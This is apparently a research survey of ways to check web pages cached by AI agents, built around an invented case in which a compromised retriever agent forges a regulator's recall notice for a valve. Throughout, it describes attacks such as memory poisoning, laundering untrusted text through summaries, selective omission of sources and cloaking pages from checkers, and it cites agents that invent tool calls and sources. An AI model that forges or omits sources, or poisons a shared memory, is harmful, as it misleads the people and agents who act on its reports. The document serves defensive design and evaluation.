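The evidence on false alarms is better, because researchers often fetch cited pages again to see whether they still support a claim. Zhang (*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, 2026) did this in October 2026 for 6,156 claim-source pairs. The pairs came from ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers that experts had checked, and each included a supporting passage from 2023.

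Of these pairs, 11.0% led to dead addresses, and another 36.4% led to pages that refused the request or failed in some other obvious way. The other 52.6% returned status code 200, which a web server sends to report success, but many of these responses were error messages, tests for bots, or empty frames whose article loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Only 40.5% of the pairs led to a usable page.

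A checker that relied on the status code would raise many false alarms. Among the sources that had supported their claim in 2023, 21.9% no longer seemed to do so, but in 217 of these 274 apparent changes the software had never received the real page. When Zhang excluded the unusable pages, the figure fell to 5.8%. An AI model made these judgements, so the percentages are approximate.

Simple tests can find most of the unusable pages. Zhang's best combination of tests flags a response if it has fewer than 930 characters, if the site redirected the request to its home page, or if the text resembles what the site returns for a made-up address. In a reviewed sample, this combination caught 79% of the unusable pages and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones.

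The valve checker should return *unreachable* for such pages, which on Zhang's sources would leave about six pairs in ten without a verdict. It should do better on pages the retriever has just fetched, since a page that loaded an hour ago will usually load again. Even so, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Semantics Delivery Network*, ran 1,430 addresses from live search results through a commercial browser service and got usable text from at most 75% of them.

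If the retriever has a subscription and the checker does not, the checker may receive only the opening paragraph and a paywall notice, and conclude that the passage is missing. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, collected the addresses that three AI models cited in answers to expert questions. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses blocked an automated request, mostly at academic publishers. An audit with an automated browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live.

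Pages may also differ by country, login or software. Zhang fetched pages from one location with both a plain request and an automated browser. The plain request failed to get a usable version of 11.4% of the pages whose main content the browser obtained, and the browser failed on 6.5% of the pages whose main content the plain request obtained. A retriever that uses a browser and a checker that doesn't would therefore get different results fairly often, even if neither was compromised.

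### Pages that vanish or change

*The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of addresses on German university websites turn over each year. At that rate, about 9 addresses in 10,000 would disappear in a day. Vanishing pages are therefore a minor problem for a cache that keeps entries for 24 hours, but a serious one for an agent memory that lasts years.

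A web archive can help distinguish a vanished page from an invented one. Rao and colleagues looked up dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, a large public archive. Across ten models and research agents, 5 to 18% of cited addresses did not load. Between 3 and 13% also had no archived copy, so they had probably never existed. But the archive is incomplete, so a missing copy doesn't prove that an address was invented.

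The rate of false alarms from edited pages depends heavily on how soon the checker fetches the page again. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, collected pages for thousands of search queries and fetched them again after 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. They compared digests of the main text and estimated, for each kind of topic, a half-life, the time in which half of the pages change. The last two columns below follow from those half-lives, if pages change at a steady rate.

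| Kind of topic | Half-life | Changed after 1 hour | Changed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days | 0.13% | 3.1% |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days | 0.18% | 4.2% |
| Finance and news | 15 hours | 4.5% | 67% |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours | 21% | 99.6% |

Most of these edits would not matter to a reader. Mansoor and colleagues used a small AI model to assess 396 changes, and it classified only 34.3% as affecting the answer to the query. The same distinction helps explain why older studies report much worse figures than Zhang's. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes earlier work in which more than 75% of web references in scholarly writing led to content that had changed since the author cited it. That figure counts any alteration, while Zhang's 5.8% counts only pages that no longer supported the claim.

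If the valve notice changes about as often as a policy page, an honest copy has a 4.2% chance of differing from the live page after a day, and about a 1.5% chance of differing in a way that matters. After an hour, those chances are 0.18% and 0.06%. If the notice changes more like a news page, the chance of any difference after an hour is 4.5%. In both cases, an early mismatch is much stronger evidence against the retriever than a late one.

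### Falsehoods that pass the check

Misses are harder to count because nobody notices them unless something else exposes the falsehood. Some will occur even if every page loads, since false text on a source the attacker controls still produces a *match*. A list of approved sources would exclude a site the attacker set up, but it would not protect against a break-in at the regulator.

A site can also send different pages depending on the visitor's network address or software. An attacker who runs the site could send the false text to the retriever and the checker, and a harmless page to everyone else. The checker would record a match, and a person who later opened the page would see nothing wrong. Fetching the page from several places helps only if the site can't recognise the checker's requests.

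A compromised retriever can also mislead without storing any false text. It could store a supplier's genuine press release praising the Model K valve and leave out the recall notice. The press release would pass the check, because the checker examines only what is in the cache. Xu, Hua and Xiao (September 2026) found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that a malicious retriever cut answer quality, measured by F1, by 19 to 31 points with the document collection unchanged.

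Running the search again and comparing the two lists of sources would not work well as a check, because even uncompromised searches vary too much. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* reports how much the websites cited by each of three AI search engines overlapped when the same question was repeated. On a scale from 0 (no shared sites) to 1 (identical sets), the median overlap was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. A missing regulator's notice would therefore look like ordinary variation. A company that knows which sources matter could instead require every report on a recall to include the regulator's page.

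### Why most alarms would be false

Fabricated entries are probably rare, which affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 10 of a cache's 10,000 entries are fabricated. The checker examines each entry once, catches 80% of the fabricated ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the genuine ones. The 5% is an assumption, close to Zhang's 5.8%, which came from sources about three years old.

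| | Fabricated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Alarms | 8 | about 500 | about 508 |
| No alarm | 2 | about 9,490 | about 9,492 |

Only 8 of about 508 alarms, or one in 63, are real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 42 hours to find the eight forgeries.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would help much more than catching more forgeries. It would leave about 58 alarms, 8 of them real. A checker that caught all ten forgeries at the current false-alarm rate would still be right in only 2% of its alarms.

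Checking early is one way to reduce false alarms. If all the entries are policy pages and only edits that matter cause false alarms, a check after one hour would produce about 6 false alarms alongside the 8 real ones, while a check after a day would produce about 145 false alarms. Blocked and personalised pages would add to both totals.

Counting alarms for each retriever may not reveal which one is compromised, either. Suppose that ten retrievers each filed 1,000 of the entries and that all ten forged entries came from one of them. Each honest retriever would average 50 alarms and the compromised one 57 or 58. Such totals typically vary by about 7 by chance, so the difference would not stand out. A retriever that had forged 100 entries would average 125 alarms and would be easy to spot.

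### Before storage, at each read or in the background

The cache can hold the valve notice back until the checker has examined it, so nobody reads the forgery if the checker catches it. One check protects all 240 readings, and the regulator has had almost no time to edit the page since the retriever fetched it. The cache must hold back replacements as well as new entries. Otherwise, the retriever could file the true notice, wait for it to pass and then overwrite it with the forgery.

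Checking at every read instead would also catch later changes, such as a genuine withdrawal of the recall at noon. But every read would then need a new retrieval, so the cache would save nothing and the analysts could read the checker's copy directly.

A background check delays nobody, but people may use a forgery before the check runs. In the example, the checker ran at 10:00, after both analysts had cited the notice. If an entry is read 10 times an hour, a check one hour after storage comes after about 10 readings. If the checks follow a fixed timetable, a compromised retriever could also store a forgery just after one check and restore the true text before the next. Random timing makes this riskier for the attacker.

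Search engines have a similar scheduling problem when they refresh their copies of the web. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes a trial on two sets of about a billion addresses each. Some websites signalled which pages had changed, and using those signals saved roughly 10 to 20% of the refresh traffic on those sites. Search engines use such signals to find pages that need refreshing, but a checker looking for forgeries would use them differently, because a mismatch is most suspicious on a page that has not changed.

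Requesting a page only if it has changed is a common shortcut for refreshing a cache, but it is unsafe here. The cache can identify its version by a tag that the server attached earlier. A compromised retriever could fetch the regulator's real notice, keep its tag and file that tag with the forged text. The server would correctly reply that the page had not changed, and a checker that relied on this reply would pass the forgery. The checker can use the shortcut only after it has compared the full texts once and recorded the tag itself. Even then, the shortcut would save little. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues on live websites, such requests took 565 milliseconds on average, and only 11.3% of servers replied that the page was unmodified.

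### Checking a sample

A company might check a random 5% of reads. If each check catches a forgery 80% of the time, each read has a 4% chance of exposing it (0.05 × 0.8). The chance of exposing it over many reads depends on why checks fail.

If the misses are independent, a later check may catch a forgery that an earlier one missed. The forgery survives *n* reads with probability 0.96ⁿ, so the chance of detection is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. If an entry missed once is always missed, 20% of forgeries can never be caught. The other 80% are caught at their first check, which happens within *n* reads with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, so the overall chance of detection is 0.8 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

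| Reads of the valve entry | Independent misses | Missed once, always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| 240 | 99.99% | 80.0% |

The true figure probably lies between those in the two columns. A rate limit may lift within minutes, so a later check can succeed. But repeated checks from the same place do little about a regional block, which may last all day, or a source that the attacker controls, which will keep returning the false text.

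The top row matters most to the first readers, because after two reads the checker has less than an 8% chance of having caught the forgery. Both analysts would very likely have used it by then. Even if misses are independent, detection takes 25 reads on average, or two and a half hours at 10 reads an hour. In that time, the writer agent may have stored its own conclusion.

Checking a random sample of reads can also multiply false alarms. An honest entry read 240 times would be checked 12 times on average. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 45% of such entries would raise at least one. If the false alarms had lasting causes, the figure would stay near 5%. A single check before storage is therefore usually a better use of effort than a dozen random ones. Repeat checks are mainly useful for pages that were unreachable the first time.

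Another option is to check a random sample of entries, once each. In the cache of 10,000, checking 10% of the entries would catch fewer than one of the ten forgeries on average, with a 57% chance of catching at least one if the misses were independent. Catching one might be enough to start an investigation of the retriever, if someone recognised the real alarm among about 50 false ones. Sampling would do little to protect the agents reading the other forgeries.

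### What the delay costs

Basu reports that checks such as re-fetching add 200 to 500 milliseconds, and considers this acceptable for agents working on their own but not for interactive use. That figure looks too low for whole web pages. Chang and colleagues studied an office assistant whose median page fetch took 1.482 seconds, and the slowest tenth took about 5 seconds or more. Zhang measured a median of 1.6 seconds for plain requests and 19.7 seconds for requests through an automated browser. A checker has to load the same pages, so it can hardly be much faster.

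The table below uses Chang and colleagues' average of 2.657 seconds for every fetch of the valve notice, whether by the retriever, an analyst or the checker.

| Arrangement over 24 hours | Fetches | Total fetching time |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 240 | 638 seconds |
| Cache without checks | 1 | 3 seconds |
| Cache with a check before storage | 2 | 5 seconds |
| Cache with 5% of reads checked | about 13 | 35 seconds |
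| Cache with every read checked | 241 | 640 seconds |

Checking an entry this popular before storing it adds almost no time per read. Even checking it on every read would save time if each check really took 200 to 500 milliseconds, since 240 checks would take 48 to 120 seconds in total.

Most pages are less popular. The repeat rates that Chang and colleagues measured imply about 2,080 distinct addresses among the assistant's 4,389 fetches. A cache that kept every page all day would avoid about 2,310 fetches, but checking each page before storage would add about 2,080 and cancel 90% of the saving. The cache with a ten-minute lifetime saved only 16.5% of the fetching time, and the checker would have to fetch again the pages that took up the other 83.5%. Total fetching time would be about 1.67 times what it was with no cache. The agents would not have to wait for background checks, but the websites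 would still receive the extra requests.

Checking a page only when a second agent asks for it would take about 500 checks instead of 2,080, because only about 500 of the addresses came up more than once. However, this would not protect the first reader, who in the valve example is the first analyst. A company could make an exception for notices that affect safety and check those before anyone reads them.

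The checker can also save time by using the slow browser only when needed. Zhang simulated starting with a plain request and switching to a browser if the simple tests flagged the result. This yielded slightly more usable pages than also sending every page through the browser, and took an average of 5.8 seconds per page instead of 20.6.

Checking every read makes the least sense where the original lookup was already quick. The remote searches that Ruan and colleagues wanted to avoid took about as long as Basu's checks, so a cache that checked every read would save little or no time. It would still save the search fee, because the checker fetches a known address instead of searching. Mansoor and colleagues' cache returns a stored answer in 5 milliseconds, so a check before each answer would make it at least 40 times slower.

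## Can signed records replace the second retrieval?

Fetching a page again takes time, fails on blocked sites and can make an honest edit look like a forgery. A record signed during the first fetch would avoid these problems, but its value depends on who signs it. The retriever's own signature proves only that the retriever wrote the entry, so a compromised retriever can put a valid signature on the forged valve notice. If a separate component does the fetching, its signed receipt shows which text came back from the regulator's address.

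General security advice can miss this distinction. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* relays a list of principles for communication between agents, one of which is that nobody should alter messages in transit. The forged notice in the valve case meets that principle, because it travels unaltered from the retriever to the cache and on to the analysts.

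### Receipts for tool calls

NabaOS, the system whose re-fetching caught 78.4% of invented sources, relies mainly on receipts. As in most agents, ordinary software called the runtime runs the tools at the model's request. In NabaOS, the runtime also writes and stores a receipt for each call, and gives the model the receipt's identifier along with the result.

| Field | What it contains | What it would show about the valve notice |
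|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number | Whether the receipt exists |
| Tool name | The tool that the runtime called | Whether the runtime fetched a page at all |
| Input digest | A SHA-256 digest of the request | Whether the request was for the regulator's address |
| Output digest | A SHA-256 digest of the raw result | Whether the stored text is the text that came back |
| Result count and facts | The number of results, and values such as names and dates | Whether an agent's claims fit the result |
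| Time and duration | When the call took place and how long it took | Whether someone has attached an old receipt to a new entry |
| Signature | A code computed from other fields and a secret key | Whether someone has altered those fields |

The model never holds the secret key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen. Basu writes that changing the result count would also invalidate the signature, but the printed formula covers only the identifier, tool name, two digests and time. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the facts unnoticed.

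The signature is an HMAC, a digest computed with a secret key. Checking it requires the same key, so an analyst who could check receipts could also forge them. A shared cache would need either one trusted component to check receipts for everyone or public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to forge them. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures, with separate keys for different kinds of record. Its programming interface offers no way to sign a model's own prose or untrusted text from a tool.

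NabaOS used these receipts to catch 94.2% of invented tool calls on Basu's benchmark. It also caught 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing, and it added about 12 milliseconds per response, far less than a second fetch would. Looking up a receipt should expose every invented call, but Basu does not explain why 5.8% got through.

Suppose the valve system used such a runtime, and the cache accepted an entry only if both digests matched its address and text. A retriever whose model had been misled could not file the forged notice, because no receipt would link that text to the regulator's address. This works only if the cache stores whole pages rather than summaries.

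The defence fails if an attacker has redirected the fetching tool to another server. The runtime then receives the forged notice and signs an accurate record of what it received. Basu acknowledges that a receipt is still valid when the tool returns false data. Claims that NabaOS labelled "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions came from tools that had returned errors. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records for the responses of language-model services, has the same limit. Its records prove that a trusted issuer linked a request to an output, but not that the output is true.

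### Signed writes to a shared memory

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines signatures with a second defence for agents that keep a long-term memory. A signing service tags each legitimate write with an HMAC over its content, session and time. When an agent searches the memory, the system ignores every entry without a valid tag.

Sharma tested this on 15 questions about an invented company's policies, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. Some attackers wrote false policies directly into the database without the key. Those attacks succeeded 93 to 100% of the time against an undefended agent and never against signed writes. Other attackers were ordinary users who submitted false policies through the normal route and received valid tags. Their success rate stayed at 93 to 100% when signing was the only defense.

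The second defence limits how often a signed falsehood reaches the model. The system retrieves up to 20 entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from them. It does this five times. A judging model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If one of 20 entries is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three of the five draws to include it, which has a 10.4% chance of happening. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time.

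Protection depends on having enough genuine entries. With ten genuine entries, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials when one poisoned entry was added and in 92.7% when three were added.

Sharma also ran a test in which the attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent wrote the poison to memory. The full defence cut attack success from 65.3% to 5.3% over 150 trials. Signing did not help, because the agent had signed the poison itself, so the whole reduction came from random sampling and voting. Sampling and voting need ten model calls per question instead of one, and they lowered the share of ordinary questions answered correctly from 90% to 85%. It is also unclear how the judging model would recognise a false company policy in real use, where nobody has listed the right answers in advance.

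Neither signing nor sampling would stop the valve fabrication. The retriever is an authorised writer, so the signing service would tag the forged notice like any other write, and the tag does not cover the claimed source. Sampling cannot help because a page cache holds one text per address, so every draw would contain the forgery. It might help in a memory that held many true notes about the recall from other agents.

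### Origin labels and the right to act

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes limiting what an agent may do with a memory based on the memory's source. When an agent writes an entry, a trusted monitor labels it based only on the channel through which the text arrived, not on the text itself.

| Origin | What the entry may do |
|---|---|
| The user or a trusted tool | Support an action such as a payment or a changed setting |
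| The agent's own notes | Inform answers |
| Untrusted outside content | Support no action by itself |

An attacker can try to make outside content look trusted by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several copies that seem to confirm each other. Louck's design counters the first two methods by labelling anything derived from untrusted content as untrusted. To counter the third, it allows an action based on an untrusted value only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action.

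Across eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against undefended agents. A defence that tracked which memories came from which others reduced the success rate to 47%. Louck's design stopped every attack and still allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

In the valve case, the outcome depends on how the company labels the retriever. If the monitor treats fetched pages as untrusted, the forged notice cannot by itself cause an agent to reorder valves or change a maintenance schedule. The analysts could still report that the recall is over, because the design restricts actions, not answers. If the monitor treats the retriever as a trusted tool, it allows the actions too. Louck argues that requiring two sources limits the damage from one compromised channel, but the published algorithm applies that requirement only to values from untrusted memory,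 so a forged notice with a trusted label would never trigger it. The design also does not cover memory shared between agents.

### Attested documents

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) checks documents before they enter a collection. Each document must carry an attestation, a signed statement of its origin that contains the source, a trust level, the time, a digest of the text, the signing key's fingerprint and a signature. The system removes hidden text before computing the digest and refuses documents whose signature is missing or invalid.

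Patil tested the system with 63 attack documents and 200 questions, using an HMAC to simulate the public-key signatures. The attestation check blocked every document from outsiders and forgers. Attacks by insiders with valid keys succeeded 8% of the time, or 11% when the insiders had adapted to the defence, the same rates as with no defence.

The full system reduced them to zero by comparing new documents with the existing collection. One of its checks flags a document that is similar, but not identical, to an authoritative one. The check measures similarity, not contradiction, so it might also flag a genuine notice withdrawing the valve recall.

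These comparisons failed when an insider replaced existing documents instead of adding new ones. Patil altered one number in each of 20 documents, such as changing 1788 to 1789, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. The system had treated the altered documents as part of its trusted baseline and never examined them. A retriever that overwrites the true valve notice makes a similar replacement.

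RAGShield's attestation check would stop the valve fabrication if the regulator alone held the signing key for its notices. If the retriever signed documents on the regulator's behalf, the forgery would pass. One remedy Patil proposes for replacement is to periodically compare stored documents with their authoritative sources, which amounts to re-retrieval.

### Checking origin and freshness instead of content

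The clearest experimental evidence for checking records by their origin comes from computer networks. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built EvidenceNet for agents that reconfigure routers, the devices that direct network traffic. After a change, trusted software called a broker collects readings from the routers to check whether the change worked. For each reading, it records the router, the command that produced the reading, a digest of the output and the time. It also records the network's epoch, a counter that rises with every successful configuration command.

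The researchers replayed three successful tasks under several conditions, three times each. In 27 of these replays, the readings looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for another record, or dated from before a fault.

| Method | Valid records admitted | Wrong-source, substituted or stale records admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the content alone | 9 of 9 | 27 of 27 |
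| Fixed checks of origin and freshness | 9 of 9 | 0 of 27 |
| The same checks plus an AI verifier | 9 of 9 | 0 of 27 |

The 27 cases show that the rules worked as designed, but they come from only three tasks, so they don't show how common such errors are. The researchers put little faith in the AI verifier because of a second test, in which they altered 24 sets of records to introduce four kinds of defect that a careful reader could see, such as a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router. Two AI models accepted all 24 sets, while a short list of rules written for those four kinds of defect rejected them all.

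The method was applied to router readings, and only part of it carries over to a cache of web documents. A separate fetching component could record the origin of each page, as the broker does. The freshness check is harder to copy. The broker detects every configuration command that passes through it, but the regulator can edit its page without telling anyone, so the cache would have to fetch the page again to detect a change.

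EvidenceNet also assumes that the broker is honest and that the routers report their state truthfully. In the valve system, the retriever does the broker's job. Zhang, Huang and Qiu acknowledge that a signature can identify who issued a record and reveal later changes, but cannot show that the issuer told the truth.

### Signatures by the publisher

If the regulator signed its own notices, the retriever could not forge one. The analysts could check the signature with the regulator's public key, without fetching the notice again or trusting the retriever or the cache. They would have to get that key through a channel the retriever does not control, because otherwise the retriever could pass off its own key as the regulator's.

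A valid signature would not show that the notice is current. If the regulator had issued a signed notice last year saying that the Model K valve was safe, the retriever could store that notice and leave out the recall, and the signature would still be valid. The regulator could limit this by adding an expiry date to each notice or publishing a signed list of the notices in force. Signatures also can't verify a retriever's summary of a notice, because they cover only the original wording.

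The main difficulty is that few publishers sign their documents. Patil writes that most government documents have no signing infrastructure. One exception is the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, whose documents the Government Publishing Office signs. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity has a technical standard for attaching signed statements of origin to digital content, but it does not help the analysts until the regulator uses it.

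### Proofs from an encrypted web session

Most websites encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. TLS lets the retriever confirm that it is talking to the regulator's server and that nobody has altered the page on the way. The retriever cannot prove this to the analysts afterwards, because it and the server share the keys that protect the data. As TLSNotary explains, it could use those keys to alter the text and compute a new checksum that matches.

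TLSNotary, an open-source project from a lab at the Ethereum Foundation, solves this by adding a second party to the session. The retriever is the prover, and the second party, which witnesses the session, is the verifier. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes two ways to do this.

In the stronger mode, the prover connects to the website but carries out the TLS handshake jointly with the verifier. Neither holds the complete session keys, so the prover cannot rewrite the page. In proxy mode, the verifier relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy that it cannot read. The prover then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its keys belong to the recorded session without revealing the keys. Proxy mode is faster, but an attacker who hijacks the route between the verifier and the website can supply a false page.

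Both modes require an honest verifier, because a verifier that colludes with the retriever can vouch for a session that never happened. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) says a proof is "checked by whoever trusts the verifier that witnessed it."

The prover can also choose which parts of the session to reveal. This protects passwords, but a compromised retriever could use it to mislead the cache, for example by revealing only the words "the regulator has withdrawn this recall" from a sentence denying reports of a withdrawal. The cache should therefore require the whole page and the address the retriever requested.

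TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports the cost of proving a response of 2 kilobytes over simulated connections.

| Connection | Stronger mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

In the stronger mode, much of the time is spent uploading about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material before the session starts, so the fibre figures are probably the best guide for a company whose retriever runs in a data centre. Longer pages need not take longer if they are public. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) reports that the time stayed almost constant between 1 and 51 kilobytes when the prover revealed the entire response, but that hiding a single byte brought the extra time back.

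The technology is still at an early stage. TLSNotary has released a first beta version and says that real-world deployments use its software. In the roadmap in *TLSNotary*, PSE, the lab that develops the software, planned a production-ready version for the second half of 2026 and listed support for TLS 1.3 as paused. The proxy-mode proof follows the key calculation of TLS 1.2, so it would not work with a website that accepts only TLS 1.3.

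The approach has already lost a prominent user because it was slow. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), which acknowledges that it is not neutral, reports that the payments service Peer moved its verification to a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer whose manufacturer vouches for the program running inside it. Peer says this cut verification time from about thirty seconds to under one. Its users must now trust the chip and its manufacturer.

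*VET Your Agent* (2025) used web proofs to show that a trading agent's decisions came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that the main bottlenecks were the delay in setting up a session and the limited amount of data each session could carry. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), existing web proof designs do not suit agents that reach services through an intermediary, partly because the intermediary might have to see private data, which is less of a concern for a public recall notice.

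For a public page, a web proof is usually not worth the trouble. The company has to run a verifier that the retriever does not control, or trust someone else's. In proxy mode, that verifier already connects to the regulator's server, so it could request the notice itself. The proof is more useful for pages behind a subscription or login, which a checker without the retriever's account cannot fetch. The stronger mode also helps with websites that block data centres, if the retriever connects from an address the website accepts.

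### Signed records and re-retrieval compared

A signed record can replace the second retrieval if a component outside the retriever's control does the first one. The company then needs only one fetch, which is already independent of the retriever. However, a second fetch by another route might have revealed that the first went to the wrong server.

The two methods also check the source at different times. Suppose the cache lists the recall as in force, and the checker finds at 10:00 that the regulator has withdrawn it. A receipt from 09:00 with a matching digest would clear the retriever of poisoning the cache, which re-retrieval alone cannot do. But the receipt would not show the recall's status at 10:00, which an analyst needs to know when deciding whether to use the valve.

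| Evidence | What it proves about the valve notice | Whom the analysts must trust | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever's signature | The retriever's account wrote the entry | The retriever | The retriever fabricates the text |
| A receipt from a separate fetcher | This text came back from a request for the regulator's address at 09:00 | The fetcher, its tools and its network route | An attacker redirects the fetch or steals the key |
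| An origin label | The text arrived through a particular channel | The monitor and the channel | The company has labelled a compromised retriever as trusted |
| The regulator's signature | The regulator issued this text at some time | The regulator and the security of its key | The regulator does not sign, or the retriever supplies an outdated notice |
| A web-session proof | The regulator's server sent this text during one session | The verifier and, in proxy mode, its network route | The verifier colludes with the retriever, or the website does not support the method |
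| Independent re-retrieval | The regulator's address serves this text now | The checker and its network route | The website blocks the checker, varies the page by visitor or has changed it since the first fetch |

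## What should happen after a mismatch?

At 10:00 on Monday, the checker finds that the regulator's page contradicts the cached valve notice. Both analysts have already cited the notice, and the same retriever has filed many other pages. The company should respond in this order:

1. Stop serving the entry to every reader, but keep a copy.
2. Fetch the regulator's page again by a third route.
3. Decide whether the page changed or the retriever stored text that the page never contained.
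4. Check the retriever's other entries.
5. Find everything that relied on the false notice, and redo it.

### Withhold first, delete later

Withholding the cached entry comes first because agents keep reading it while people investigate. At 10 reads an hour, agents would read the forged notice five more times during a half-hour investigation. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair system for agent memories that withdraws a faulty item and everything derived from it before repairing anything. Skipping the withdrawal roughly halved the repair time but left every affected item readable during the repair.

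The cache should quarantine the entry and record what came from it before deleting it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends this order for bad material because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. For the valve notice, that evidence includes the forged text, its writer, when it was written and which agents read it. The company should also suspend the retriever's permission to write, or the retriever could file the notice again.

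Until the third fetch resolves the mismatch, the analysts should see the notice marked as under review and treat the recall as in force. Leaving a safe valve out of service for an hour is usually a smaller mistake than using a dangerous one.

### Did the source change, or did the retriever lie?

If the third fetch also returns "This recall remains in force", the checker is probably not at fault. The page's date makes a revision since 09:00 unlikely, and an archived copy or a call to the regulator could confirm whether there was one. If the third fetch returns the retriever's version instead, the company should investigate the checker and its network route.

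None of this establishes whether the retriever lied or made a mistake. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) groups faulty and adversarial agents together because the other agents cannot tell them apart. The company needs to know which happened before it trusts the retriever again, because removing an intruder would not stop a model from inventing the missing half of a page.

A pattern of mismatches is more informative than a single one. Google had a similar problem when it used 16 programs to extract facts from web pages. If a program reported that Barack Obama was Kenyan, either the page contained that claim or the program had misread it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with five programs and eight pages, in which 12 reports say he is American and 12 say he is Kenyan. The tie is misleading because three of the programs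 tend to agree with one another, so the Kenyan reports that come only from the other two are probably misreadings. The paper's method estimates the reliability of programs and pages together. It starts with a guess, uses that guess to judge each report, revises the guess and repeats until the estimates settle.

The same comparison works for retrievers. Suppose that the checker has examined 20 entries for each pairing of a retriever and a source, with these invented results:

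| Mismatches in 20 checks | Retriever A | Retriever B | Retriever C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Manufacturer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Standards body | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| News site | 9 | 8 | 10 |

All three retrievers fail often on the news site, which suggests that the site edits its articles frequently. Retriever C also fails 10 of its 60 checks on three unrelated sources. If honest entries independently fail 5% of the time, ten or more failures in 60 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand, so the problem is most likely in retriever C. Someone still has to read the mismatched texts, because a retriever that uses a different browser or login from the checker could produce the same results without an attack. High figures in every cell would suggest a problem with the checker or with software that all the retrievers share.

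This method works only when different retrievers visit some of the same sources. If only retriever C visits the regulator's site, the company cannot tell whether C or the site is causing the mismatches until another retriever fetches some of the same pages. A careful attacker can also avoid creating a pattern by forging a single notice, or by forging only pages from the news site, where mismatches are routine.

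### The retriever's other entries

Once the retriever is suspected, the checker should examine every entry the retriever has filed. The company rarely knows when a compromise began, so it makes sense to start with safety notices and recent entries and work backwards. At Chang and colleagues' average fetching time, re-fetching 1,000 entries one at a time would take about 44 minutes. The cache can label the entries unverified in the meantime. Mismatches on the oldest entries will be the hardest to interpret.

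### Why deleting the notice is not enough

Suppose the first analyst saved the conclusion "Model K valves may return to service" in the shared store at 09:25. At 10:05 the company replaces the forged notice with the real one. The analyst's conclusion remains in the store, with no link to the cache entry. On Tuesday, another agent asks whether it can use a Model K valve and finds the conclusion.

Shen and colleagues tested this kind of persistence in the same study as the three-role experiment. When agents using the memory system Graphiti made a single decision and stored nothing, a filter that hid revoked policies cut unsafe actions from 44.2% to zero.

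For the write-back test, the researchers took 714 runs in which a first agent had chosen the unsafe action. In 356 runs, they stored the agent's decision directly as a new record. In the other 358, they passed it through Graphiti's ordinary intake software, which selected what to keep. New agents then faced related tasks at three later steps.

| How the decision entered the store | Filter | Unsafe at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
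|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored directly | Off | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Stored directly | On | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Graphiti chose what to keep | Off | 81.8% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Graphiti chose what to keep | On | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The filter still hid the revoked policy, but it did not hide the decision, because the store treated the decision as current. The large gap between the second and fourth rows comes mostly from how many decisions survived. All 356 directly stored decisions remained as current records, while the intake software kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded, leaving 22 current. The decisions that survived intake were just as dangerous. With the filter on, 19 of the 22 runs with a surviving decision led to an unsafe action at the first later step. Another eight runs were unsafe at that step without a surviving decision, so write-back does not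 explain every failure.

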